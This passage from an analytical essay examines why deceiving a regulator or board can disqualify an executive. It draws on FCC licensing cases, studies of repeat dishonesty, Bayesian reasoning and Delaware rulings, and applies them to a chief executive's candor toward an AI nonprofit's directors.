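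A year later Mikva wrote the opinion that took a Boston television station from RKO General, one of the country's biggest broadcasters and a subsidiary of General Tire & Rubber. In December 1975, while RKO was trying to renew its Boston license, a rival applicant accused General Tire of bribing foreign officials and keeping secret accounts. RKO told the FCC in January 1976 that the charges had "no factual or legal foundation". The next month the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American companies' dealings with investors, opened a formal investigation of General Tire. RKO did not tell the FCC about the SEC's preliminary findings until May, although General Tire had already told its shareholders. In July 1977 General Tire published a report, required by its settlement with the SEC, in which it admitted extensive misconduct.

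The FCC refused to renew RKO's licenses in Boston, New York and Los Angeles in 1980. *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Mikva, 1981) rejected most of the agency's reasons. The agency had condemned old trading practices under a standard it had not clearly announced at the time. It had also found, without a hearing on intent, that RKO deliberately filed false financial reports. Only RKO's lack of candor was strong enough to support the decision in Boston.

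RKO argued that its statements were technically correct because it had claimed only that its rival had not proved the allegations. Mikva answered that the issue was "not so much what RKO said as what it had failed to say". A defendant in a lawsuit can leave the other side to prove its allegations, but an applicant for a public license has to supply the facts the agency needs. Newspapers had reported the SEC investigation, and the rival applicant had sent the FCC some of General Tire's disclosures, but neither excused RKO's silence. Similarly, in Britain, Jon Frensham's failure to report his arrest was not excused by the FCA already knowing about it.

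The opinion is less clear about intent. Mikva wrote that no proof was needed that RKO's officials knew of General Tire's wrongdoing in early 1976 or willfully intended to misrepresent it. RKO was responsible for what reached the FCC even if its parent company had withheld the facts from it. Yet he also described the omissions as "calculated" and said RKO had plainly decided to stonewall. *Swan Creek* later cited the case as authority that intent is essential. The two opinions can be reconciled if the necessary intent is to keep the agency from getting a full account, and if a company cannot escape responsibility by dividing its knowledge among offices.

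The court sent the New York and Los Angeles licenses back to the FCC because RKO's evasions had taken place in the Boston case. In August 1987 an FCC judge ruled against RKO on the Los Angeles station and 13 others, calling the company a broadcaster of unprecedented dishonesty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *RKO Appeals Revocation of Its Broadcast Licenses* (1987), RKO denounced the ruling as one-sided and full of factual and legal errors. RKO eventually sold its stations to other companies.

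### Changing the story at a hearing

RKO and WADECO had something awkward to conceal before their cases reached a hearing. The Ohio applicants in *Swan Creek*, Jerry Toth and Thomas Gardull, hurt their case most by trying to explain away their own honest testimony. They applied in 1987 to build a radio station in Swanton and the next year applied for another in Lima, relying on the same money. Toth told the hearing judge that Lima was a fallback and that "there is no way" they could finance both.

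That answer put their finances in doubt, and the case went back for a further hearing. The partners now testified that they had always planned Lima as a cheap automated station with no employees, which they could afford alongside Swanton. But their application had promised at least five full-time staff, local news and hourly weather reports. Comparing the application with the two rounds of testimony was enough for the FCC to disqualify them from the Swanton contest.

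The hearing judge had found that filing both applications was an honest mistake and that the partners had admitted it frankly. Rogers upheld the disqualification because they later tried to retract those admissions. The FCC had also found that they could not afford the station, but the court did not need to decide this. Rogers added that the partners were inexperienced, had first applied without a lawyer and did not seem to be running a fraud. She thought losing Swanton was enough and saw no reason to keep them from seeking other licenses.

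The FCC's *In re Applications of Herbert L. Schoenbohm* (1998) involved a much smaller privilege, an amateur radio license in the Virgin Islands. A court had convicted Schoenbohm of using illicit access codes to make long-distance telephone calls. At first he described the conviction accurately to the FCC. Two months later he wrote that he had been convicted "solely of having knowledge in my mind" of certain codes, and at the hearing he again spoke of possessing numbers, not using them. The appeals court's decision in his criminal case contradicted him. He said he had only meant to clarify that he had not owned a physical device, but conceded that the word "possession" had caused confusion.

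Schoenbohm also misled the hearing about a radio conversation. FCC rules barred him from encouraging people to lobby the agency privately on his behalf. On the air, he said he could not ask for political help but that others could, then gave out his congressional delegate's name and telephone number and suggested what a letter might say. He testified that he had only been explaining the rules. The FCC did not believe him and refused to renew his license, citing the false testimony and the fraud conviction but not the lobbying itself. Because of the conviction, *Schoenbohm* is weaker evidence than *Swan Creek* that deception at a hearing is enough on its own to disqualify an applicant, though the FCC rejected his claim of rehabilitation partly because of how he had testified.

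### Brown's objection to the agency's questions

A rule against deceiving a regulator also gives the regulator power over anyone it chooses to question. In the late 1950s, Brown accepted that the FCC could refuse a license for misrepresentation. But he objected to rival applicants searching each other's pasts for anything that might look like dishonesty, and to the FCC using questions about truthfulness to investigate people's politics.

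His main example was Edward Lamb, an Ohio lawyer who owned a television station in Pennsylvania. In 1948 Lamb denied having Communist affiliations. In 1954, when his license was up for renewal, the FCC charged that his denials were false and that he had been a member of the Communist Party. The case was officially about whether he had told the truth, but it became an inquiry into his old associations and a book he had written after visiting the Soviet Union. Two witnesses recanted and accused the agency's representatives of getting them to lie. The FCC renewed the license in 1957 after finding that his denials were not knowingly false.

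The reasoning in *WOKO* does little to prevent a case like this. If a false answer counts against an applicant even when the truth would not have mattered, an agency can create a ground for denying a license by asking an intrusive question and waiting for a false answer. Brown thought applicants should be free to refuse a question that had no bearing on any lawful qualification or that unreasonably restricted political or religious freedom. If they gave a misleading answer to a question the FCC had no right to ask, they should at least be able to argue that the answer deserved less weight.

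The Supreme Court's decision allows for that limit, because Jackson wrote about false information that the agency could "lawfully" require. The FCC could legitimately ask about ownership, finance and an owner's role in management, so Brown's argument would not have changed the outcome for WOKO, WADECO or Rice's companies. The argument does show that a candor rule needs limits on what the supervisor can ask.

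Brown's complaint about competitors is harder to act on. Rivals had strong reasons to exaggerate, but they also drew attention to what RKO was leaving out and obtained the letters that defeated WADECO. He suggested ignoring irrelevant accusations or marking down applicants who made irresponsible ones, which would discourage the worst accusations without silencing other competitors.

### Whether the FCC is even-handed

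The FCC has never treated all deception alike. Before *WOKO* it had forgiven several broadcasters for similar concealment, and in one case it restored a license after new owners took over a station whose founders had misrepresented its financing and control. Jackson thought the FCC might have become tougher because its leniency had evidently deterred no one, and he held that the agency was not bound to repeat that leniency. This gives the FCC useful freedom to adjust to the facts, but it also makes it hard for a broadcaster to predict the penalty for lying.

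Mikva also observed that the FCC seemed to treat misconduct by corporate owners more gently than misconduct by individuals, and he could see little justification for it. The agency explained that a company can replace its managers, whereas an individual may not change so easily. In the RKO case, however, Quello (1980), in *Concurring Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello*, called the original decision against the company a "gross injustice" and complained that his colleagues had overruled both their own hearing judge and their staff.

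Small operators have continued to lose licenses. In 2019 the FCC revoked the licenses and permits of three California FM stations represented by William Zawila. Radio World reported that the case depended largely on his conduct, which the FCC characterized as stonewalling and misrepresentation. When he later asked to modify other stations, the agency considered those findings again and turned him down, Radio World also reported.

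Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the largest owners of American television stations, planned to buy Tribune Media. In July 2018 the FCC sent the deal to a hearing, partly to decide whether Sinclair had been candid about who would control some of the stations it proposed to sell. Sinclair denied misleading the agency. The deal collapsed the next month, before any judge had heard the evidence. In May 2020 Sinclair agreed to pay $48 million to settle this and other investigations, and it kept its licenses. Sinclair was able to resolve with money the kind of question over which Schoenbohm lost his amateur license, though this does not prove favoritism, because nobody can say what a hearing would have found.

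Even when the FCC pursues a case to the end, the broadcaster can stay on the air for years. RKO's dispute began with a Los Angeles renewal in 1965, and it was still operating all three stations when the court ruled in 1981. Zawila's case went back to 2003. In August 2023, the FCC sent seven low-power television licenses held by the Hispanic Christian Community Network to a hearing, with alleged misrepresentation and lack of candor among the issues. Venta (2025), in *FCC Report 6/22*, reported that the judge released her initial decision in June 2025, almost two years later. A broadcaster that expects to lose has a financial reason to prolong the process, because it can keep earning money from the station until the case ends.

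## Why deceiving a supervisor is held to disqualify

British tribunals and American judges have both ended careers and businesses over things people hid from a regulator, sometimes when the hidden facts would have done less damage. The Supreme Court's remark in *WOKO*, that concealment may matter more than the facts concealed, leaves most of the reasoning unstated. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

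1. A supervisor has to rely on reports that it cannot fully check.
2. A person who has deceived a supervisor is more likely than other people to do so again.
3. A fine does not make that person's later reports reliable enough to use.
4. The person should therefore not hold a position in which a supervisor has to rely on their reports.

Like other fitness tests, this one is about future risk, not what the person deserves. The argument is incomplete because it shows only that the risk is higher, not that it is high enough to justify losing a capable executive. There is some good evidence about the size of that risk, but hardly any of it concerns chief executives.

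### What a supervisor can check

A supervisor who can count the cash does not need to trust the cashier. In a standard economics experiment, by contrast, nobody can check an individual's report, because people roll a die in private, report the number and are paid according to what they report. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 429 experiments of this general kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. The researchers could not tell whether a particular participant had lied, but they could detect lying in a group. A fair die comes up six about one time in six, so a group that reports far more sixes than that must include some liars.

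A regulator that receives similar returns from thousands of firms can compare them for signs of deception, but a board has only one chief executive, who mostly reports on one-off events. Audits help, as do employees who can go to the directors without asking permission, but auditors also get much of their information from management. A board therefore has to rely on the chief executive's honesty more than managers lower in the company rely on their subordinates' honesty.

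### Whether people who deceive do it again

The largest body of evidence on repeat misconduct concerns American financial advisers, whose disciplinary records are public. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected the records of about 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. They counted only six of the 23 kinds of disclosure in those records as misconduct, including final regulatory and criminal findings and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award. They left out pending complaints and those the adviser had defeated.

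In an average year, 0.60 percent of advisers received a new misconduct record. Among registered advisers with at least one record, 27 percent had two or more, whereas only about 2 percent would have if misconduct were random. Medical malpractice occurs at a similar rate, roughly 1 percent a year, but affects more than half of American physicians at some point, so one claim is much weaker evidence about a doctor than one misconduct record is about an adviser.

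The risk of repeat misconduct declined with time. After a misconduct record, an adviser had an 11 percent chance of another in the following year, about 4 percent in the fifth year and 1.5 percent in the ninth, which is still two and a half times the ordinary rate. Egan and colleagues also compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Those with a record were still five times as likely as the average adviser to offend, so bad firms do not explain the pattern. But that is only about 3 percent a year, so most advisers with a record get no new one in a typical year.

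For chief executives, these figures are better evidence that past misconduct predicts further misconduct than of how strongly it does. About a third of the disputes involved misrepresentation or the omission of key facts, but the victims were usually customers, who tend to notice when they lose money, while a misled regulator may never find out. Repetition could also look more common than it is if advisers with a record attract closer scrutiny, or less common if the worst offenders leave the industry before they can offend again.

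In *Executives' 'Off-the-Job' Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014) used background checks to identify chief executives' and chief financial officers' legal infractions, from traffic violations to domestic violence, and the luxury goods they owned. Executives with legal records were more likely to be named in a Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement release about fraudulent reporting. Owning expensive houses, cars and boats predicted fraud by other insiders and unintentional errors in the accounts, but not fraud by the executives themselves, and these links grew stronger the longer the chief executive stayed.

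The researchers acknowledged that their samples were small, because background checks are expensive, and that firms with fraud or errors were heavily overrepresented. They also knew only about misreporting that the authorities had caught and pursued, and certain executives may gravitate to certain firms. The results suggest that a legal record raises the odds of fraud, but they don't show how likely a particular executive with a record is to commit it. An essay published by the American Association for Physician Leadership describes later studies that link rule-breaking and materialism to suspicious trading, reporting errors and excessive risk-taking. A board might reasonably look harder at an executive with these traits. But a speeding ticket is far less serious than misleading the directors, and it is no substitute for evidence that the executive did so.

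The oldest evidence seems to weigh against inferring general dishonesty from one deception. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave 10,865 American schoolchildren, aged 8 to 16, a battery of 33 tests of honesty, self-control and altruism in the classroom, at home, at play and in athletics. *Vindicating virtue* (Croom, 2014) reports that the average correlation between any two tests was about 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A child's behavior on one test therefore helped only slightly in predicting behavior on another. Some philosophers have concluded that labels such as "honest" and "dishonest" do not describe people very well.

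The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) distinguishes consistency, which means showing a trait across very different situations, from stability, which means showing it whenever a similar situation recurs. Gilbert Harman and John Doris, the philosophers best known for attacking the idea of character, questioned only consistency. Their criticism would be a serious problem for a test of general honesty, but a candor test can rely on stability, because an executive who hid a bad result from the directors last year may face almost the same choice this year.

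Total scores across many tests also correlate more strongly than scores on single tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.20, the standard formula gives a correlation of about 0.71 between the total score on ten tests and the total on another ten. A supervisor who can review ten of an executive's past reports can therefore judge the executive's candor much better than one who has caught a single bad report.

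Newer experiments more directly support the view that dishonesty is a stable trait. Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, tested 1,916 people three times, up to three years apart, on tasks in which lying brought a reward and did not incriminate the liar. They varied the task, the size of the reward and its form (money or an escape from tedious work). Dishonesty was strongly consistent in most cases. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, Isabel Thielmann attributed the contrast with earlier research to the very different situations that research had used. Cohn and Maréchal (2018), in *Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct*, found that students who cheated on an experimental task were also more likely to misbehave at school. None of the participants in these studies had a career at stake, or a supervisor who would go on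 relying on what they said.

### How much one misleading report proves

Suppose a supervisor checks one report and finds it misleading. The likelihood that the executive misleads habitually depends on how common habitual misleaders are and how often other executives get things wrong.

Imagine 1,000 executives, of whom 100, or 10 percent, habitually mislead their supervisors. Thirty percent of their reports are misleading, against 2 percent of the reports from the other 900. If each executive files one report, the habitual misleaders produce 30 misleading reports and the others produce 18. A misleading report therefore has a 30 in 48 chance of coming from a habitual misleader. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

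(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 62.5%

One misleading report raises the probability from 10 percent to 62.5 percent. But if honest error is more common, and 5 percent of the other 900 executives' reports mislead, they produce 45 misleading reports instead of 18, and the probability rises only to 40 percent.

How the supervisor came across the report makes an even bigger difference:

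| What the supervisor knows | Others mislead 2% of the time | Others mislead 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| It checked one report, which was misleading | 62.5% | 40% |
| It checked two reports, and both were misleading | 96% | 80% |
| At least one of fifty reports was misleading | 15% | 11% |

The calculations for several reports treat each one as independent, which favors the supervisor, because an honest executive can repeat the same mistake. The bottom row shows the risk of searching someone's past. Over fifty reports, even an executive who misleads 2 percent of the time will probably do so at least once, so finding one example proves little. If the investigator also discloses that the other 49 reports were accurate, that is strong evidence against a habit, because a habitual misleader would have produced about 15 misleading reports. These figures give some support to Ralph Brown's complaint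 about broadcasters combing through their rivals' histories.

The starting figure of 10 percent is also a guess. At 2 percent, one misleading report would raise the probability only to about 23 percent, even with the lower rate of honest error. Abeler and colleagues found that people "lie surprisingly little" in experiments, which might favor a low figure, but executives are not a random sample of the public. *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* (Houdek, Bahník and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with 2,124 participants that let people choose between two similar tasks, only one of which allowed cheating. Those who chose the task in which they could lie for money reported higher scores. A powerful job with weak supervision could attract dishonest people in the same way, although the experiments do not show that it does.

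Rules that require proof of intent or recklessness filter out honest errors. A supervisor that punishes every inaccurate statement has weaker evidence that the people it removes are unfit.

Whether to remove an executive depends on the harm each possible mistake would do, as well as the probability that the executive is a habitual misleader. If keeping a habitual misleader would do as much harm as removing an honest executive, removal makes sense above 50 percent, so the supervisor would remove the executive at 62.5 percent but not at 40. If keeping the misleader would do three times as much harm, the threshold drops to 25 percent, and removal makes sense in both cases. This supports a stricter test where the potential damage is greater, but a stricter test will also remove more people who would have been honest from then on.

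### What a fine leaves unchanged

A fine gives an executive a reason not to be caught again. The executive can respond by telling the truth or by hiding things better, and the supervisor may be unable to tell which for some time, because in both cases the reports it receives have nothing obviously wrong in them.

Still, a fine might change behavior. In *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field* (2016), researchers tested the honesty of public transportation passengers. Dishonesty in the tests correlated with fare-dodging, but fare-dodgers who had just been fined behaved more honestly in the tests than other fare-dodgers. But this difference did not appear when the researchers added context to the task, and a test given just after a fine cannot show how the person will behave a year later.

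The advisers' records cover a longer period. By definition, each misconduct record in the study by Egan and colleagues involved an adverse outcome, such as a settlement, a regulatory penalty or the loss of a job. Advisers with such records went on to offend at five times the average rate. The data cannot show whether they would have offended even more without these consequences, but the consequences did not bring their risk down to normal. Jes Staley's history loosely fits this pattern. He approved Barclays' misleading letter the year after regulators had fined him, though that fine was for a lack of care, not a lack of integrity.

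A supervisor could also keep the executive and check more. Research summarized by the American Accounting Association shows that auditors treat allegations of personal misconduct against executives and directors as a sign of risk, and that their extra work can offset some of the harm to financial reporting. In the fare-dodging experiment, cheats who cared about their image cheated less when the researchers could check their answers afterward. Closer checking might be enough for a finance manager whose figures come from bank statements, but it is a much poorer substitute for trust in a chief executive, who can influence which tests the staff run, what they write down and who gets promoted.

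When a company removes someone, that person can still get a similar job elsewhere. Among the advisers with new misconduct, 48 percent left their firms within a year, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. But 44 percent of those who left joined another advisory firm in that time, so about three-quarters of the offenders stayed in the industry. Those who moved tended to join firms that already employed more people with misconduct records, and firms that hired more of them were less likely to dismiss advisers for new offenses. This is a good reason to let a regulator disqualify people across an industry, since the employers most willing to hire offenders may also be the worst at supervising them.

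### Whether the threat of a ban makes executives say less

A harsh penalty for misleading a supervisor could leave the supervisor less informed. A chief executive who fears losing their career over one badly chosen sentence may stop sharing early doubts and rough estimates, and send the directors only statements that lawyers have approved. Those statements might be accurate, but they would arrive later and contain less of what the executive thinks.

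Involving lawyers does not guarantee candor, either. Lawyers worked on both the Barclays letter and the edited bank letter in the WADECO case, and the careful drafting contributed to the lack of candor.

A duty to volunteer information, such as Britain's, helps by making silence risky too. But it also creates an incentive to send the regulator everything, including hundreds of pages in which the one important fact is hard to find. A supervisor would then need to treat burying a fact as evasion.

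It makes more sense to protect people who admit how little they know. "The tests look fine so far, but I haven't seen the full results" is a candid statement even if the full results turn out to be terrible. British tribunals' definition of recklessness allows such a statement because the speaker has disclosed the risk. The FCC's more lenient treatment of spoken statements has a similar effect.

It is unclear how large the chilling effect would be. The experiments on cheating cannot settle this, because their participants had to report a result and could not refer the question to a lawyer. The effect would probably be largest where a supervisor punishes honest mistakes, because even a truthful executive would then have reason to fear speaking. A ban reserved for knowing or reckless deception would probably discourage honest conversation less, but an executive who does not trust the supervisor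 to distinguish such deception from an honest mistake may still keep quiet.

### When hiding the truth is the rational choice

An executive may also have good reason to conceal something if admitting it is nearly as damaging as being caught. Jon Frensham and Staley both had something to lose by being open with the FCA.

Let A be the executive's loss from admitting the problem, D the loss from being caught hiding it, and q the chance of being caught. An executive who cares only about these losses will hide the problem whenever q × D is less than A. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing a career counts as a loss of 100 and the chance of being caught is 20 percent. The expected loss from hiding the problem is then 20, so a selfish executive will hide it if admitting it would mean a loss of 50.

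A harsher penalty for deception does not help much here, because a lifetime ban is already close to the worst penalty a professional regulator can impose. The supervisor can instead raise the chance of discovery above 50 percent, which may be impossible, or reduce the penalty for admission below 20 by treating the underlying failure more leniently when the executive reports it. Leniency is not always an option, since a regulator cannot promise to overlook a serious fraud just because the person responsible mentioned it first.

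None of this makes a concealer's later reports more reliable. An executive who hides bad news whenever it is advantageous will presumably do so again, which is what worries the supervisor. But a replacement would face the same incentives, and this point is more difficult to answer. If everyone in the job would hide the truth, disqualifying one person after another would achieve little, and the supervisor should change the rules.

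The dice experiments suggest that not everyone behaves this way, since many participants told the truth when lying would have earned them more money. Choosing a different person can therefore change the outcome even if the incentives stay the same. The choice probably matters less when honesty could end a career than when it means giving up a few dollars, so a supervisor that wants the truth should pay attention to both the person and the incentives.

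### One lapse, and credit for correcting it

A single deception can come from panic or bad advice. Among the 63 people in the experiment *How often do you cheat?*, only eight were honest on all three tasks, while 28 cheated on one, 17 on two and ten on all three. The researchers concluded that dishonesty was stable across the tasks, but these counts only weakly support that. If everyone had had the same 49 percent chance of cheating on each task, about nine people would have stayed honest, 24 would have cheated once, 23 twice and seven every time, which is close to the actual counts. With so few participants, one instance of cheating did little to identify habitual cheats.

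A defender of disqualification can accept most of this, because the argument needs only a raised risk of deception, not proof of bad character. The two are easy to confuse, and the language of integrity in British cases adds to the confusion. A supervisor that has caught one misleading statement should consider how deliberate it was, whether there were others and what the person did next. The existing rules often allow for such differences, as the milder outcomes for Andrew Tinney and the *Swan Creek* applicants show.

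The advisers' risk of a new offense falls steeply over time, which also favors letting people return eventually. Some of that fall may reflect the worst offenders leaving the industry, and some of the early repeat offenses may be further complaints about the original conduct. Even so, a permanent ban on someone who has behaved well for a decade would be hard to justify by the risk of repetition alone.

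Prompt correction deserves particular weight because it separates honest mistakes from deception better than the original statement does. If the habitual misleaders among the invented executives volunteer a correction to one misleading report in ten, while the others correct half of theirs, then 12 of the 48 misleading reports in the first version of the example are corrected. Habitual misleaders account for three of those 12 (25 percent) and for 27 of the 36 uncorrected reports (75 percent). If honest error is more common, at 5 percent, the probability that an executive who corrects a misleading report is a habitual misleader is only about 12 percent, barely above the starting probability.

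Giving credit for admissions may also encourage more of them. The most direct evidence comes from a study of children aged 3 to 7, *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* Hearing "Pinocchio" or "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which lying ends badly, did not reduce lying. Hearing the story of George Washington confessing to damaging a cherry tree did increase truth-telling. The finding may not carry over to executives, who are adults with legal advice, but it gives no support to the idea that frightening people is enough to make them honest.

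Credit for a correction should depend on its timing. A correction made when nobody else suspects a problem is good evidence of honesty, but even someone who habitually misleads people would offer one after a journalist calls. The prompt report of Frensham's conviction deserved little credit for a similar reason, since a conviction is public and he could hardly have hidden it for long.

It should also matter whether the supervisor has already acted on the false report. An executive who corrects a test result the day before the directors vote on a launch gives them a chance to change their minds. If the correction comes a month after the launch, the executive may already have benefited from the deception and also be seeking credit for correcting it.

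## How candor toward a board differs from candor toward a regulator

A board can dismiss a chief executive for a lack of candor without proving that there was one. It is usually enough that the directors no longer believe what they hear, although the executive's contract may then require the company to pay severance. A regulator that wants to ban the same person has to find grounds in the law, produce evidence and, if the person objects, defend the decision before a tribunal or court. The duties differ in most other respects too:

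| | Candor toward a board | Candor toward a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Company law, the executive's contract and the company's own policies | Statutes and the regulator's rules |
| Scope | Anything in the business that could affect the directors' decisions | Matters within the regulator's legal remit |
| Judge | The directors, and a court only if someone sues | The regulator, then a tribunal or court |
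| Sanction | Dismissal, loss of pay, occasionally damages | A fine, a ban or the loss of a license |
| Appeal | Usually none against a loss of confidence, though the executive can sue over the contract | A legal right to challenge the decision |

An executive's duty of candor toward a board covers more subjects than the duty toward a regulator. A retailer's directors expect to hear that a new product line is failing, which may not interest any regulator. But breaking the duty toward a regulator usually has worse consequences for the executive, because a ban from the regulator also rules out similar jobs at other companies.

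A dismissal proves less because there is no appeal. Directors who want a new strategy or dislike the chief executive may complain about candor instead, and nobody independent will test the complaint unless it goes to court.

### What Delaware officers must tell directors

Much of the American law on what executives owe their directors comes from Delaware, because many of the country's large companies incorporate there. OpenAI's nonprofit is also incorporated there. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on proper information, and they rarely second-guess a board's business decisions. That presumption is harder to believe if the chief executive kept something from the board.

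John Haley was chairman and chief executive of Towers Watson, a consulting company, and was going to run the combined company after its planned $18 billion merger with Willis Group, an insurance broker. Some investors thought the deal was bad for Towers Watson, and the two companies decided to renegotiate because they feared its shareholders would reject the merger. Haley was Towers Watson's chief negotiator. According to *City of Fort Myers General Employees’ Pension Fund v. Haley*, a case summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, shareholders alleged that before the new talks he had received a presentation from a large Willis shareholder showing how his long-term share awards could grow fivefold in the new job. He did not tell his board. He then won a bigger special dividend for Towers Watson's shareholders, they approved the merger, and he received a pay package similar to the one in the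 presentation.

A lower court dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit, reasoning that the directors already knew he would probably get a raise and that the presentation was only a proposal. In June 2020 the Delaware Supreme Court revived the suit by four votes to one. It held that the shareholders could overcome the business judgment rule by adequately alleging three things:

- Haley had a material interest of his own in the deal.
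- He failed to disclose that interest to the board.
- A reasonable director would have considered it significant when evaluating the deal.

Haley had given the directors general updates that did not mention the pay proposal, and the court held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that these updates were not enough. The court relied partly on testimony from an independent director, who said he would have wanted to know about the pay discussion before Haley renegotiated for the company. Davis Polk's *Delaware Supreme Court weighs in on materiality standard for board disclosure* described the decision as a warning to executives who negotiate mergers to "err on the side of disclosure" about possible conflicts.

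Sherry (2020), in *CEO sold out shareholders for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged*, reported that the dissenting justice thought the details added nothing material to what the board knew. That is a reasonable view of the raise itself, but according to the shareholders, the directors did not know how large it might be or that a major investor in the other company had discussed it with their negotiator. Either fact could have persuaded them to send someone else to negotiate. The ruling let the lawsuit continue without deciding whether Haley had done anything wrong.

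Shareholders in Delaware have to show that the hidden fact would have mattered to a reasonable director. This standard is more forgiving than the one in *WOKO*, which did not depend on whether the truth would have changed a decision.

Cases like Haley's are uncommon. The law firm Morris James notes that courts have given less guidance on what directors must tell each other than on what they must tell shareholders. Pillsbury, another firm, advised boards to ask about conflicts of interest instead of relying on people to disclose their own.

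Haley stayed silent about a deal that was before the board, whereas the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) dealt with problems inside the business. Shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources of letting a culture of sexual harassment develop, harassing employees himself and failing to report the problem to the directors. Employees had filed two rounds of coordinated complaints with a federal agency, and the first led to a walkout in 30 cities.

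The court refused to dismiss the claim, holding that officers, the executives who run a company day to day, owe a duty of oversight just as directors do. They must try in good faith to set up systems that get important information to the board, and must either deal with the warning signs they see or report them upward. As agents, they must also disclose facts they should know might affect the board's decisions. Until then, according to Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non Director Corporate Officers*, the state's courts had expressly recognized oversight duties only for directors.

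An officer is generally responsible only for their own area of the business, but no officer may ignore credible evidence that the company is breaking the law. The duty is presumably broadest for a chief executive, whose area is the whole company.

Winning damages from an officer is much harder than showing that the officer kept quiet, because the plaintiff must also prove bad faith, such as consciously ignoring a warning sign. In December 2023 the same court dismissed a claim by Segway, the scooter company, against a former president who had allegedly failed to tell the board about customer problems and declining sales. The court saw these as everyday business problems and found no sign of bad faith. An officer can therefore lose the board's confidence, and the job, over an omission that a court would not penalize.

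### When the board governs a nonprofit

What a reasonable director would want to know depends on what the board is meant to protect. Haley's pay mattered because it might have weakened his efforts to get a good price for shareholders. If a nonprofit's mission is to make AI safe for everyone, its directors need to know about a failed safety test even if no customer would ever notice the fault and fixing it would cost almost nothing. An executive who reports only what affects revenue could leave those directors badly informed, even if the same reports would satisfy an ordinary company's board.

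Enforcement also differs. Shareholders brought the suits against Haley and the McDonald's executive, but a nonprofit has no shareholders. In the United States, the state attorney general is usually the official who can sue to protect a charity's assets and purpose. Attorneys general oversee many charities and rarely know what happens in the boardroom, so the directors' power to dismiss the chief executive may be the only remedy anyone uses in time.

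Unlike a regulator, a board cannot fine an executive for refusing to answer and does not have to publish its rules or hold a hearing before it acts, even if the company has a public mission. A very broad mission, such as benefiting humanity, also makes it easier to mistake disagreement for concealment. Almost any fact about a powerful AI system bears on that mission, so a director who dislikes a decision can nearly always find something the chief executive should have mentioned. The board can reduce this problem by listing in advance the events it expects to hear about.

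### Telling directors different things to win a vote

Directors vote together but often talk to the chief executive one at a time. Suppose the chief executive of a frontier developer needs three of five votes to release a model. One director worries about safety, so the chief executive tells her that the head of safety supports the release. Another director distrusts the head of safety and would vote against anything he favored, so the chief executive tells her that the head of safety opposes the release. At least one of those statements is false, and if the chief executive knows it, this is misrepresentation.

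Ordinary persuasion can look like a lack of candor. The chief executive might talk to one director about revenue and to another about the model's medical uses, and everything said to both might be true. Directors expect this kind of selection, but it becomes a lack of candor if it deprives some of them of a fact they need. If the chief executive mentions a failed test only to the director who is bound to find out, the others will vote without knowing about it, although nobody has lied to them.

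A practical check is whether the chief executive would be comfortable if all five directors compared notes. The executive could justify emphasizing different points to different directors, but not telling them contradictory facts.

A regulator could prove this kind of deception more easily if it happened in official correspondence. The FCC had written reports or testimony to compare in the Rice and *Swan Creek* cases. Conversations with directors may leave only memories, and each director may have heard what they hoped to hear. The board could reasonably lose confidence in the chief executive on evidence too weak for a ban. It would have better evidence if it asked the chief executive about the conflicting accounts with every director present, because they would all hear the same answer.

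In British finance, misleading colleagues could also breach the duty to act with integrity, even if no one misled the FCA. Andrew Tinney breached that duty by responding recklessly to an allegation sent to Barclays' chairman, though he avoided a ban.

### Staying silent about a launch

In the second case, the chief executive makes no false statement, but the directors learn from the news that the company has released a new AI product. They had never asked to approve launches, and the chief executive says this one seemed too minor to mention.

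The *Haley* test does not fit well, because the board was not considering a transaction and the chief executive had no obvious private interest. The agent's duty in the *McDonald's* decision fits better. The directors could have delayed the launch if they had known about it, so the case depends on whether the chief executive should have realized they might want to delay it.

It would be unfair to judge a chief executive's decision not to tell the board about a launch by how popular the product became, because a small demonstration can unexpectedly attract millions of users. Documents from before the launch would be more useful. If they showed that the company had reserved extra computing power and briefed journalists, or that staff had raised safety objections, it would be difficult to believe that the launch seemed too minor to mention to the directors.

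Without evidence of that kind, one silence gives the directors better reason to adopt a new rule about launches than to dismiss the chief executive. A second silence after they adopt the rule would be far more serious, because the chief executive could no longer claim to have misjudged what they wanted to know.

An executive who doesn't tell a regulator about a product launch might break no rule. A senior manager at a British bank would have to disclose the launch if the Financial Conduct Authority would reasonably expect to hear about it, but a company whose product needs no approval may not have to notify any regulator. An executive can sometimes argue that a matter is outside a regulator's remit, but not that it is outside the board's, because the board has authority over the whole company.

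### How a lie to the board can become a regulator's business

Boards pass on to regulators what executives tell them, so one deception can breach the duty of candor to both. Barclays, for example, relayed Jes Staley's account of his friendship with Jeffrey Epstein to the FCA in a letter.

McDonald's had a similar experience with its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, whom it dismissed in November 2019 over a relationship with an employee. The company treated the dismissal as without cause, which let him keep a large severance package. It later sued him, alleging that he had hidden relationships with other employees from the board's investigation, and he returned cash and shares worth $105 million. In January 2023 the SEC said that his concealment had also led McDonald's to mislead the public about why he left. Without admitting or denying this, he accepted a five-year ban from serving as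 an officer or director of a public company. He deceived his employer first, but the SEC could act because investors then received a misleading account.

### Crispin Odey and his executive committee

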